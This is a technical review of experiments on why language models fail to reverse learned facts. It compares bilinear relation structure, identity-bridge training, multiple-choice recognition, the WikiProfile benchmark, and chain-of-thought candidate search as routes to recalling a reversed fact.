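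Everyone in a family had the same middle and last names, which made the test easier. Given "Julian Scott Wall", the model had only to choose a first name. Each family had three fathers, so picking one of them at random would score about 33%. The failing model that the researchers studied most closely scored below 40%. The successful one scored above 98%, which guessing can't explain.

To see how the successful model stored relations, Kim and colleagues fitted a matrix M to each relation. For two people with representations s and o, the score for "the husband of s is o" is

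score = sᵀ M o

This form is called bilinear. Suppose each person has only two numbers, with Ann = (1, 0) and Ben = (0, 1), and take the following husband matrix. The right half of the table is the same matrix transposed, with its rows and columns swapped.

| Person in the question | Husband: Ann | Husband: Ben | Wife: Ann | Wife: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

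The husband matrix gives "Ann's husband is Ben" a score of 1 and "Ben's husband is Ann" a score of 0. The transposed matrix gives "Ben's wife is Ann" a score of 1. The reversed fact gets the same score as the original for any vectors, because sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs. For example, if Carol = (3, 1) and Dan = (1, 2), the husband matrix scores "Carol's husband is Dan" at 3 × 2 = 6, and the transposed matrix scores "Dan's wife is Carol" at 2 × 3 = 6.

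An inverse rule could apply to new facts this way because all couples share the relation's matrix. If the model learns that Carol's husband is Dan by adjusting Carol and Dan's representations until they fit the husband matrix, those representations automatically fit the wife matrix too. In Zhu and colleagues' table, by contrast, every couple needs its own entry for each direction.

In the successful model, the fitted matrices from the middle layers picked out the right person more than 95% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The transposed husband matrix also worked well as a wife matrix, and the transposed brother matrix worked well as a sister matrix. The researchers didn't transpose the son matrix to get a father matrix, probably because the result would mean "parent of this boy", which could be the father or the mother. In the failing model, neither the fitted matrices nor the transposed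 ones worked.

They then edited the models to give a woman a new husband from the same family. Both models learned the edit, but only the successful one usually updated the facts that follow from it, such as who the new husband's wife is. This may be the best evidence in these experiments that a model can apply an inverse rule to a new fact, because the model learned the edit in one direction, after its main training had ended.

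### "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice"

Ma, Huang and colleagues tried a different approach that doesn't need any pair to appear in both orders. They added sentences that map an entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. These sentences add no information about who is married to whom, but they can change the solution the model learns.

Their theory concerns a one-layer transformer and builds on an earlier result that gradient descent, among all the weight matrices that fit the training data, tends towards one with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is small when a few patterns account for the whole matrix. A single couple, Alice and Bob, is enough to show the main idea. The model has to learn the 1s below, and g is the link from Bob back to Alice, which no training sentence mentions.

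| Name in the question | Link to Alice | Link to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | g | 1 |

For this matrix the nuclear norm is √(3 + g² + 2|1 − g|). If g is 0, the norm is about 2.24. It is lowest when g is 1, where it equals 2, because the two rows are then identical and one pattern covers both. So the cheapest way to store the trained links also creates the reverse link. Without the identity sentences, Alice's link to Bob is the only 1 that the model must learn. With the other two links at zero, the norm is 1 + |g|, which is lowest when g is 0. The reverse link never forms. (The full proof handles many couples, and guarantees only that the reverse link is positive.)

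Bob's row now links him equally to Alice and to himself, so the word "wife" has to determine which one the model chooses. Ma, Huang and colleagues assume that "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite vectors, so if "husband" raises the scores of all the men's names, "wife" raises the scores of all the women's. They reasonably defend this assumption as an idealized version of what pretraining teaches, but it means their model doesn't learn from examples that the two relations are inverses.

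They then finetuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a pretrained model with a billion parameters, on 100 couples formed by pairing names at random. Training on the husbands alone left accuracy on the wives at about zero, and adding "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help. A reworded version did:

- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice"
- "The name of Bob is Bob"

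With this data, the model correctly answered about half of the questions such as "The wife of Bob is?", and did about as well on parents and children. The researchers chose the weight decay that gave the highest score on these questions, so the figure is somewhat optimistic.

The model is never trained to produce Alice's name when given Bob's. But if it represents "Alice's husband" internally as Bob, the second training sentence trains it to go from Bob to Alice without naming Bob. The model can also just copy Alice's name, which is already in the question. At first it did copy the name in the question, and almost always answered "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife. This habit had mostly faded within 200 training steps, but correct answers became more common only slowly.

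The result shows that a pretrained autoregressive model can learn to reverse facts without reading them in reverse. The model didn't pass the strict test of applying a rule learned from other couples, because every tested couple had its own bridging sentences.

### A sharp transition in a different skill

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues report that models suddenly become able to reverse facts given in the prompt as the training data grows. They describe this as an understanding of inverse relations, but it does not show that a model can apply the inverse rule to facts it learned in training.

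Researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on sets of three invented people. Each set included one pair of inverse facts, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", and one symmetric fact stated in both directions. Another 500 sets stated each relationship in only one direction. The researchers then tested the models on three kinds of question.

The first kind of test stated a fact about unfamiliar people in the prompt and had the model complete the reverse, as in "A is the father of B. B is the son of". Accuracy was near zero with 2,000 training sets. With 10,000 sets in ten wordings each, it was 95% for inverse relations and 97% for symmetric ones. With only one wording, it was 13.5% and 18.7%. Even a two-layer model could reach about 85%. The prompt contains only two names and the answer is always the one that isn't repeated, so a model could answer correctly by matching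 names, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

The second kind asked about the one-direction facts in the models' weights but kept the names in the trained order. Having read "A is the father of B", a model had to answer "Who is the son of A?" With 2,000 sets, accuracy exceeded 95%. This is real generalization from example pairs to test pairs, but it concerns the relation word, and the model still produces B from A. (Accuracy fell below 5% with 200,000 sets, probably because a model of fixed size had too many names to memorize.)

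The third kind, the strict test, gave B and asked for A, and accuracy was far lower. The best reported score appears to be about 50%, with 2,000 training sets, and accuracy fell towards zero as the number of sets grew past 100,000. More examples should have helped if the models had been learning an inverse rule from the example pairs.

Even the 50% may not reflect reversal. The researchers shuffled the sentences in each paragraph, so B's name would come before A's about half the time. Each paragraph also named only three people. A model that remembered which three belonged together could score about 50% by guessing between the other two.

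### Why the results disagree

| Study | Model | Facts in both orders | Names | Reverse questions on test facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 24 layers, from scratch | 140 pairs | One token | No better than chance |
| Wang and Sun, symbols | 1 to 18 layers, from scratch | All facts about 2,500 to 100,000 entities | One symbol | Reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.975 |
| Wang and Sun, names | Various depths, from scratch | All facts about 50,000 entities | Two tokens | 0.0% |
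| Kim and colleagues | 206 million parameters, from scratch | All facts about 500 families | Three words, two of them shared by the family | Near 100% in some runs, low in others |
| Ma, Huang and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, pretrained | None | Two tokens | About 50% |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues | 12 layers, from scratch | 2,000 to over 100,000 sets of people | Three parts | About 50% at best, falling towards zero |

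Training from scratch doesn't explain which models learn the inverse rule, because some models trained that way succeeded and others failed. It may make the rule easier to learn, since the model can organize all its knowledge around a few relations, but none of these studies compared training from scratch with finetuning a pretrained model on the same facts.

The number of example pairs probably matters more. Zhu and colleagues used 140 pairs and Berglund and colleagues used 30, while Wang and Sun's smallest dataset had 2,500 entities and six pairs of relations. A model can easily memorize 140 pairs without finding any pattern in them. But more examples alone aren't enough, because Wang and Sun's models failed completely on two-token names even when the dataset had 50,000 entities.

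Name length has the clearest effect. The evidence includes Wang and Sun's comparison and a direct test by Ma, Huang and colleagues, who varied name length in their husband-and-wife task. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names such as "Sophia", and 10% for three-token names such as "Catalina". Kim and colleagues used full names longer than any of these, but the question already contained all of the answer except the first name.

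Regularization, which means any pressure on a model to find simpler solutions, matters too. With weight decay λ and learning rate η, each training step changes a weight w roughly as follows, where u is the update that reduces the loss:

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · u

Weight decay shrinks weights towards zero unless training keeps reinforcing them, which favors one shared rule over thousands of separately memorized facts. Kim and colleagues saw no success below a weight decay of 1.0. In Ma, Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose from 12% at a weight decay of 0.15 to a peak of 55% at 0.30, then fell to 33% at 0.45. These values aren't comparable between studies, because the shrinkage per step also depends on the learning rate. Wang and Sun's settings shrink each weight by 0.0025% per step, less than the 0.006% that Zhu, Liu and colleagues used at their highest learning rate. So stronger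 weight decay doesn't explain why Wang and Sun succeeded with symbols while Zhu, Liu and colleagues failed with names.

The experiments also differ in whether the entity in the reverse question ever came first in a training sentence, and none of the researchers tested this separately. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment it never did, so the model had learned to produce the entity but not to use it as a cue. Wang and Sun's entities took part in several relations, each in a random direction. An entity with one fact for each of the six pairs of relations would have only a 1 in 64 chance of always coming second. Kim and colleagues' family members also appeared in both positions, and "The name of Bob is Bob" puts Bob in both. A model may need training on names in both positions to learn that a name in its input and the same name in its output refer to the same person. Repeating Zhu and colleagues'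 experiment with a few unrelated facts that put each test entity first would test this.

### Is there an inverse rule in ordinary pretrained models?

None of these studies shows a pretrained model reversing newly learned facts without special help. Kim and colleagues say they haven't verified their bilinear structure in large pretrained models, where different kinds of knowledge may have different structures. Ma, Huang and colleagues used a pretrained model, but had to add special sentences to make it reverse anything. Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained the pretrained GPT-2 small further on their invented families. Its accuracy on inverse relations rose from 6% to 99%, with most of the increase between 30,000 and 50,000 sets, but they tested it only on facts given in the prompt.

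Finetuning experiments suggest that if models do learn an inverse rule, they don't apply it to newly learned facts. Pretrained models have read a huge number of facts in both orders, yet Llama-7B (Guo et al.) and Gemini (Lampinen et al.) almost never reversed facts they had learned in one order during finetuning. Golovneva et al. found that reverse training on general text didn't help models reverse facts about new celebrities either.

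A pretrained model could still have a rule that works only on facts from its original training. Kim and colleagues' editing results are weak evidence against this. In their successful model, the structure that reversed old facts also reversed new ones. LLaMA-2 almost never reversed the BAKE edits after ordinary finetuning, but those edits had to replace an answer the model already knew, and the two studies finetuned their models differently.

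Researchers could test this more directly by mixing invented facts into the text of an ordinary pretraining run from the start. Each fact would appear in only one order, and the people in it would have short names that also appear in other sentences. The model would then learn these facts alongside real ones that it reads in both orders. If it still couldn't reverse the invented facts, that would mean models fail to learn the inverse rule in pretraining as well as in finetuning.

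## Can a model recognise a reversed answer that it cannot produce?

Models can often recognise a reversed answer that they cannot produce. After finetuning on facts that put the name first, models that almost never produce the name from the description can pick it out of four options about 72% of the time. Models that learned their facts from ordinary text do as well on reverse multiple-choice questions as on forward ones, although nearly all of them recall fewer answers in reverse. But neither result shows that a model trained on "A is B" has stored a link from B to A. If the options include A, the model can start from A and check whether it leads to B, which requires only the link it learned in training.

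### Multiple choice after training in one order

Lin and colleagues finetuned six open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the invented celebrities from Experiment 1, leaving out the subset that stated facts in both orders. They then asked the models about every fact in both directions, first as an open question and then with four options. The wrong options came from the same subset as the right one, so each model had seen all four names equally often.

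For the open questions, they measured how many of the correct answer's words appeared in the response. The table gives the range across the six models, in percent. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

| Order in training | Question | Open answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Forward (gives the name) | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | Reverse (gives the description) | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
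| Description first | Forward (gives the description) | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |
| Description first | Reverse (gives the name) | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |

The second row shows recognition without recall. The third row shows that recognition isn't simply an easier version of recall, because the models could produce the answer but couldn't recognise it. After training on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne", Llama-2-13B named Hawthorne when asked an open question, but chose Leona Hargrove from a list that included both names.

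Lin and colleagues argue that models do not choose the right name just because they often saw it near the description. The names and descriptions in the description-first facts also appeared together in training, yet the models' choices for those facts were close to random.

The same pattern appeared in two 70-billion-parameter models and in a separate dataset of invented book titles and plots. General damage from finetuning is an unlikely cause, because scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most two points. The main weakness is the small number of facts, as the researchers wrote thousands of questions about only 60 people.

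### Recall that starts from names

Lin and colleagues propose that models have a bias towards starting from names. When a question or its options contain a name, the model recalls what it learned about that name. This works for name-first facts, because the model can recall the description from the name. It can't do this for description-first facts, and it mostly fails to start from the description instead.

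To see where recall starts, the researchers asked four of the finetuned models to write the most relevant fact before choosing an option. Between 70.5% and 100% of these facts had a name as their subject, depending on the model and question type. The rate was at least 90.9% when the original chat models answered questions about 149 real celebrities. In one case, Llama-2-13B wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and then chose him, although the composer was Hawthorne.

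Written sentences are weak evidence, since English sentences about people often start with a name anyway. The researchers therefore also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between tokens. For each layer they calculated

saliency = | Σ A ⊙ ∂L/∂A |

Here A holds one attention head's weights, ∂L/∂A measures how much the loss would change if those weights changed, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The sum runs over the layer's heads. In the middle and later layers of two Llama-2 models, names influenced the answer more than descriptions did, whether the options were names or descriptions. The model's attention to the options therefore doesn't fully explain the difference.

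For name-first facts, writing down a fact first made all four models more accurate on forward multiple-choice questions and less accurate on reverse ones. Llama-2-13B's score rose from 66.8% to 96.0% on forward questions and fell from 70.3% to 48.9% on reverse ones. This is likely because a forward question contains only one name, while a reverse question contains four. The prompt asked for a single fact, so the model had to choose one name before writing anything about the others. Once it had written "Xavier Pendleton is", it could copy the description from the question.

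The bias was hard to remove. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed near chance even when the models trained on description-first facts for 20 passes instead of three. Adding practice questions about other celebrities helped the models with those celebrities but not with the original ones.

Lin and colleagues also trained two models to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. Llama-2-7B could then produce the name from the description for 92.1% of name-first facts, measured by word overlap, but it scored 55.2% on multiple-choice questions of the same kind. On description-first facts, it scored 100% on open forward questions and 24.5% when given options. A model may therefore have the link that a question needs and still fail to use it when the question includes a list of names. Neither success nor failure at recognition proves whether the link exists.

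The bias may come from pretraining text. The researchers extracted about 100,000 sentences that mention people from English Wikipedia and had Llama-3-70B identify each sentence's subject. In 76.9% of the valid sentences, the subject was or included a person's name. The researchers see a strong causal link, but they didn't test it by training a model on text with a different balance. They did rule out the possibility that names work better because they are short. When they used invented names longer than the descriptions, multiple-choice scores were still 51.7% to 61.0% for name-first facts and 23.0% to 28.2% for description-first ones.

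### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues studied facts that models had picked up from ordinary training. They built a benchmark called WikiProfile, which has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The ten questions are:

- two that supply the original passage up to the answer, to test whether the model has encoded the fact
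- four open questions without the passage, two forward and two reverse, to test recall
- the same four questions with four options each, to test recognition

The researchers tested 13 models, from the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, with and without thinking. They took eight responses to each question, about 4.5 million in all, and had Gemini-2.5-Pro grade the open answers. A fact counts as *encoded* if the model, always with thinking turned off, passes at least one of the two encoding questions, which means getting more than half of its gradable responses right. A fact counts as *known* only if the model passes all four recall questions.

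Passing at least one of two questions, the standard for encoding, is much easier than passing all four, the standard for knowledge. If a model had the same independent 80% chance of passing each question, it would appear to have encoded 96% of the facts but to know only 41% of them. A model's results on the same fact aren't independent, so the real distortion is smaller, but the definitions still account for part of the gap between encoding and knowledge. They don't affect the comparison of forward and reverse recall, because both require a model to pass two questions.

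The researchers tried to ensure that every question had a single answer. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has several, so they asked for the film "directed by Paola Cortellesi" that premiered there. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the questions and used Google Search to look for other valid answers. Checking that the forward and reverse questions made a valid, non-trivial pair removed 31.5% of the facts that had reached that stage, and searching for other answers to the reverse question then removed another 13.1%. Finally, the researchers reviewed by hand the 237 facts on which the strongest models had all failed at least one question, and rejected 43.

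This filtering should prevent most errors caused by one-to-many relations, but the added details can give the model another way to answer. If it has learned which films Cortellesi has directed, it may be able to name the right one without having learned anything about the festival. Some reverse questions may therefore be easier than they would be without the added details.

### What the models stored and what they recalled

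GPT-5 had encoded 95.3% of the facts but could recall only 61.8% without thinking. For Gemini-3-Pro, the figures were 98.1% and 72.4%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models now fail mainly because they can't recall facts they have stored.

This is clearest for obscure facts. The researchers compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the least viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it had encoded, it knew 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones, a gap of 21.3 points.

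Smaller models had also stored far fewer facts. The table shows results for the Gemma 3 family. The last column is the second column divided by the first.

| Gemma 3 model | Encoded | Encoded, and known without thinking | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | Share of encoded facts known without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 13.0% | 6% |
| 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 28.9% | 24% |
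| 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 32.8% | 37% |
| 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 31.6% | 47% |

Calderon and colleagues say that scaling increases what these models store but doesn't necessarily improve what they can access. The last column suggests otherwise. Failures of recall became more common as a share of all facts because the larger models had more stored facts to fail on. As a share of the facts each model had stored, they became less common. (These figures combine both directions, so they don't show whether the larger models were better at reversal.)

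GPT-5 recalled 74% of encoded facts in reverse, against 82.9% in the forward direction, and every other model except Gemini-2.5-Flash also recalled less in reverse. The gap remained when the researchers included facts that the models hadn't encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. They found no significant effect of wording in 104 tests comparing formal and conversational versions of the questions.

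GPT-5's nine-point gap is the net result of failures in both directions. Its overall scores imply that it could answer about 65% of its encoded facts in both directions, about 18% only forward and about 9% only in reverse. A simple one-way failure wouldn't produce the reverse-only facts, but ordinary variation in training text could. "Forward" here means the order of the entities in one Wikipedia passage, and other pages may usually state the same fact in the opposite order.

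With multiple choice, the reverse disadvantage disappeared. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Guessing can't explain this, because a model also had to pass both versions of each multiple-choice question. A model that guessed independently each time would pass a given question less than 3% of the time.

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5's direction gap shrank from 9 points to 2 because its score rose by 12 points on forward questions and 19 on reverse ones. Gemini-3-Pro's popularity gap fell from 21.4 points to 12.5. (The 21.4 is presumably the 21.3-point gap above, rounded differently.) Thinking did not narrow the direction gap for Gemini-2.5-Flash or the Gemma 3 family. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly,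 and less than 20% of those they hadn't encoded.

Calderon and colleagues report the effects of popularity and direction separately, even in their appendix, so their results don't show whether the reverse disadvantage is concentrated among obscure facts. If well-known facts reverse better because the training text states them in both orders, the gap between directions should be smallest for the most viewed pages and largest for the least viewed. Each of those groups contains roughly 430 facts, which is probably enough to detect a large difference.

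### Checking the options forwards

Calderon and colleagues argue that if models lacked knowledge in both directions, they would struggle with reverse questions in any format. Since the models do well when they can see the answer, the researchers conclude that the models have that knowledge in both directions and fail only to recall it.

That doesn't follow, because the options change the task. Suppose a model has learned only to go from a band to its bassist. An open question gives it Bobby Paterson and asks for the band, which requires the link it lacks. A multiple-choice question gives it Paterson *and* four bands. The model can start from each band, Aᵢ, and choose the one that best predicts the bassist, B:

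chosen option = the Aᵢ with the highest p(B | Aᵢ)

Every term is a forward probability, the kind that training on "A is B" raises. To answer the open question this way, the model would have to try every band it knows, whereas with multiple choice it has to try only four. It doesn't have to write out these steps, since a transformer could retrieve something about each option as it reads it, then compare the results with the question.

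The effect of word order in Lin and colleagues' experiment favors this explanation. The models recognized only the facts they had learned name-first, for which they could start from a name in the list and reach the description. For facts learned description-first, checking the names requires a link from name to description, which the models lacked. If training in one order stored the association both ways, the models should have recognized both kinds of fact about equally well.

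Lin and colleagues say their result shows that models can understand that a name and a description refer to the same person, and they call it a counterexample to the claim that models can't understand that A and B are equivalent. But they explain the multiple-choice results by suggesting that models recall facts starting from names, which would produce the correct answers without any reverse link.

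The objection also implies that the advantage will vanish if the model can't see the options. This fits earlier results from Berglund and colleagues and from Lampinen and colleagues, whose models did not favor the correct name when the researchers scored candidate names without showing them to the models. The comparison is not controlled, because Lin and colleagues used different models, but all three studies used the same invented celebrities.

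WikiProfile's reverse questions are well suited to forward checking. The options are candidates for the entity that came first in the passage, which is often the title of the Wikipedia page. A model probably knows more about a page's subject than about a detail mentioned further down, so the options give it a good starting point. Some wrong options are also easy to rule out. When the model is asked which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, the options are Love and Money, Set the Tone, Deacon Blue and Friends Again itself, which the wording of the question practically eliminates.

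GPT-5 answered most of the reverse questions without being shown any options, so none of this means that it has only forward links. The disagreement is about facts that a model can recognise but not produce. For those facts, Calderon and colleagues are right that the model holds enough information to answer, and that showing it a candidate answer helps it use that information. Their results don't show that the information is stored in both directions.

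To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could finetune a model on invented name-first facts, confirm that it recognizes the reversed answers, then edit its weights so that a name no longer leads to its description. If recognition depended on forward checking, it would now fail. If the model had stored a separate link from description to name, it could still pick the right person.

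### Why yes-or-no questions gave a different result

He and colleagues also tested recognition, but they found that models accepted more facts when the more frequent name came first. This seems to conflict with the multiple-choice results, but the two tests differ in several ways:

| | He and colleagues | Calderon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One claim, to accept or reject | Four options, one correct |
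| Relations | Four symmetric relations | Many kinds of fact |
| What changes with direction | Which name comes first | Which entity the question gives |
| Entities | One with over 100,000 mentions, the other often under 1,000 | Entities from a broad sample of Wikipedia pages |
| Models | 7 to 32 billion parameters | From 1 billion parameters to the largest commercial models |

The difference in prompts probably matters most. For a model to accept "Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona", its association between the two names must be strong enough to produce the answer "True". With multiple choice, the right option only has to score higher than three others, so a weak association may be enough. A general tendency to reject claims about obscure people would lower the true-or-false score, but it would affect all four multiple-choice options similarly if they were equally obscure.

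Forward checking alone doesn't explain the asymmetry. Each yes-or-no prompt contains both names, so a model could start from Diego Maradona wherever his name appeared. But the description-first results show that models don't always start from the entity that would help them. If they tend to start from the subject of the claim, they would do worse when they have learned little about that person. He et al. didn't examine how their models reached an answer, so this explanation is a guess.

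WikiProfile could also contain an asymmetry that depends on entity frequency. He and colleagues found a significant asymmetry only when one of the names was relatively rare. If only a minority of WikiProfile's facts pair a rare name with a more common one, the overall average might not show the effect.

Model size is a weaker explanation. The large commercial models may know more about obscure entities, but Calderon and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, about as large as those He and colleagues used. For every model, the gap between directions was much smaller with multiple choice than with open questions.

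Testing the same models on the same facts in both multiple-choice and yes-or-no formats would settle most of this. For the Maradona brothers, one multiple-choice question could ask for Raul's sibling and list Diego among four equally famous footballers, and another could ask for Diego's sibling and list Raul among four equally obscure people. The yes-or-no questions would also need to include false pairs. If the asymmetry appeared only in the yes-or-no answers, the format would be responsible, but if it appeared in both formats, averaging is probably obscuring it in WikiProfile's results.

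## How can step-by-step reasoning recover a reversed fact?

A model can recover a reversed fact by searching through the forward facts it has learned, but only if the question narrows the possibilities to a list short enough for the model to check. Step-by-step reasoning also improves recall in other ways, and the published experiments don't show how much of the improvement on reverse questions comes from this search.

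### Searching through candidates

Suppose a model has learned to go from A to B, and a question gives it B. It can then:

1. use the clues in the question to list candidates A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ
2. recall the forward fact about each candidate, which gives B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ
3. answer with the candidate whose Bᵢ matches B

This is the forward check that a model can make on a multiple-choice question, except that the model has to supply the options.

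In the comments on a forum post by Berglund, Tong and colleagues, one reader described getting GPT-4 to do this for "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" The reader's prompt told GPT-4 that, if it didn't know, it should "list out some famous celebrities and their mothers' names". A successful search might look like this:

| Candidate | Mother the model recalls | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| George Clooney | Nina Warren | No |
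| Brad Pitt | Jane Hillhouse | No |
| Tom Cruise | Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Yes |

Once GPT-4 has written that Cruise's mother is Pfeiffer, the fact is in its context, where models reverse facts easily, so it never has to use its weights to recall Cruise from Pfeiffer's name.

The reader said that this usually worked and linked to two conversations, but gave no success rate. The prompt also gave the model a hint, since the original question doesn't say that Pfeiffer's son is famous, and her surname doesn't help because Cruise doesn't use it. The reader expected a more capable model to learn to search without the hint. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) suggests that models need to learn this kind of skill. It reports that four reasoning models did not produce their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve that reasoning.

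The last step can also fail. Another commenter pointed out that Cruise's mother goes by different names, and one of the researchers agreed that she was a poor example. A model that recalled one of her other names might reject the right candidate.

### How many candidates are too many?

The chance of success is roughly

P(success) = P(the list includes A) × P(the model recalls B from A and notices the match)

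For the second factor, we can use 79%, the share of cases in which GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent. The other numbers below are invented. We assume that the model lists up to 50 candidates and that everyone in the group is equally likely to be listed, except in the first row, where the model lists nearly the whole cast.

| What the question reveals about A | Possible answers | Chance that the list includes A | Chance of success |
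|---|---|---|---|
| A acted in a particular film | 20 | 95% | 75% |
| A is a popular celebrity | 1,000 | 5% | 4% |
| A is someone the model has read about | 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.004% |

The last row shows why the method fails when the cue is uninformative. The model may have learned the forward fact, but nothing in the question prompts it to produce the right name. Cruise is an unusually easy case because he would be near the top of most lists of celebrities. Berglund and colleagues suggested that readers who wanted to test the curse themselves try minor celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents', since these cases are harder.

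A weak link from B to A could greatly help a model that searches through candidates. If "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" moved Cruise from 500th to 30th on the model's list, the model still couldn't name him immediately, but it would find him by checking the top 50. For the invented celebrities in Experiment 1, however, the researchers found no sign of even a weak link.

A model could also write a much longer list. At 15 tokens per candidate, 1,000 celebrities would take 15,000 tokens, which is feasible for current models. But every extra candidate adds another chance of error. If the model wrongly assigned Pfeiffer to one in every thousand other celebrities, a list of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of containing at least one false match. A model that went through the list in random order and stopped at the first match would then succeed only about 50% of the time.

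Such mistakes are easy to make because the name the model needs is already in the question and can be copied from there. Llama-2-13B made a similar mistake in the multiple-choice experiment by Lin and colleagues when it attributed Uriah Hawthorne's symphony to Xavier Pendleton.

### Reasoning helps when the question names the person

Allen-Zhu and Li say their models' accuracy on inverse search was virtually zero whatever the prompt. But their numerical results for chain-of-thought reasoning come from other tasks, in which the question names the person.

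For those tasks, the researchers finetuned models that had already learned the invented biographies. Some models learned to answer immediately, while others also practiced writing a "hint" first, such as the person's birth month or major. They then tested all the models on people who had not appeared in the finetuning questions. The table gives accuracy in percent. The rankings of majors are arbitrary scores from 0 to 99.

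| Task | People in the practice questions | Guessing | Trained and tested without hints | Tested with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person's birth month even? | 10,000 | 50.0 | 75.9 | 94.2 |
| Which person's major ranks higher? | 50,000 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| How far apart are the two majors? | 50,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

The hints helped because the models could recall them in the forward direction. In the birth-month task, the model wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. It scored 94.2%, close to the 95.5% it would score if it always answered correctly after a correct hint and guessed otherwise.

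In the ten kinds of inverse-search question, the model was given one to six details about a person and had to supply a first or full name. Allen-Zhu and Li don't describe any version in which the model listed candidates before answering, so the near-zero scores don't directly show that listing candidates first fails.

Step-by-step reasoning would almost certainly have failed, though. The researchers chose names, birth dates, universities and employers independently at random, so knowing where someone worked gives no clue to their name. Their models could also process only 512 tokens at a time. If each candidate took ten tokens, a model could check about 50 of the 100,000 people, and the right one would be among them only 0.05% of the time.

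In one case, reasoning helped GPT-4 work backwards. It could often produce the preceding verse of the Bible, but almost never the preceding sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*. Given the text of verse 9:5, it could recall the verse's number, subtract one to get 9:4, then recall the text of that verse.

A model can find the Bible verse before a given one by recalling the given verse's number, subtracting one, and reciting the verse with that number. This works because Bible text on the internet has verse numbers both before and after the verses, so a model can learn to go from text to number and from number to text. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore don't count this method as true inverse search. The task is also much easier than finding a person from facts about them, because subtraction leaves only one candidate.

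They suggest adding line numbers to other important documents for the same reason. They also suggest putting reversed statements in the training text or letting the model retrieve documents.

### Why thinking helps even without a search

Thinking also improves recall on questions that don't seem to require any steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with thinking on or off. They used 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 template-generated questions from EntityQuestions.

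The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions required only one fact, and the researchers found no evidence that thinking helped more on the complex questions.

Gekhman and colleagues show how thinking can help recall in general, but not whether it helps reversal in the same way, because they don't compare forward and reverse questions. Their EntityQuestions ask for a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label, a book's author or a person's spouse, and any of these could be a reverse question for a model that had read the fact in the other order.

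Researchers proposed two mechanisms and tested both on Gemini-2.5-Flash. One is extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more processing before it answers. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length as the original thinking. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the repeated phrase on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

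To test whether thinking mode alone explained the improvement, the researchers also tried writing the phrase only once. The longer filler did consistently better, which suggests that the additional tokens mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the input reached about 2,000 tokens, then shrank.

Allen-Zhu and Li had tried something similar by adding the word "dot" several times before an answer about a birth month or a major, but it made no noticeable difference. Unlike Gemini, their small models had no training in extended thinking, which may be why the padding didn't help.

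The other proposed mechanism is factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. To test it, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking and removed any that repeated the question or linked an answer to it. They then gave the remaining facts to the model, either as extra context with thinking off or in place of its original thinking. Both methods clearly outperformed filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with the list of facts worked as well as the full thinking and used far less text.

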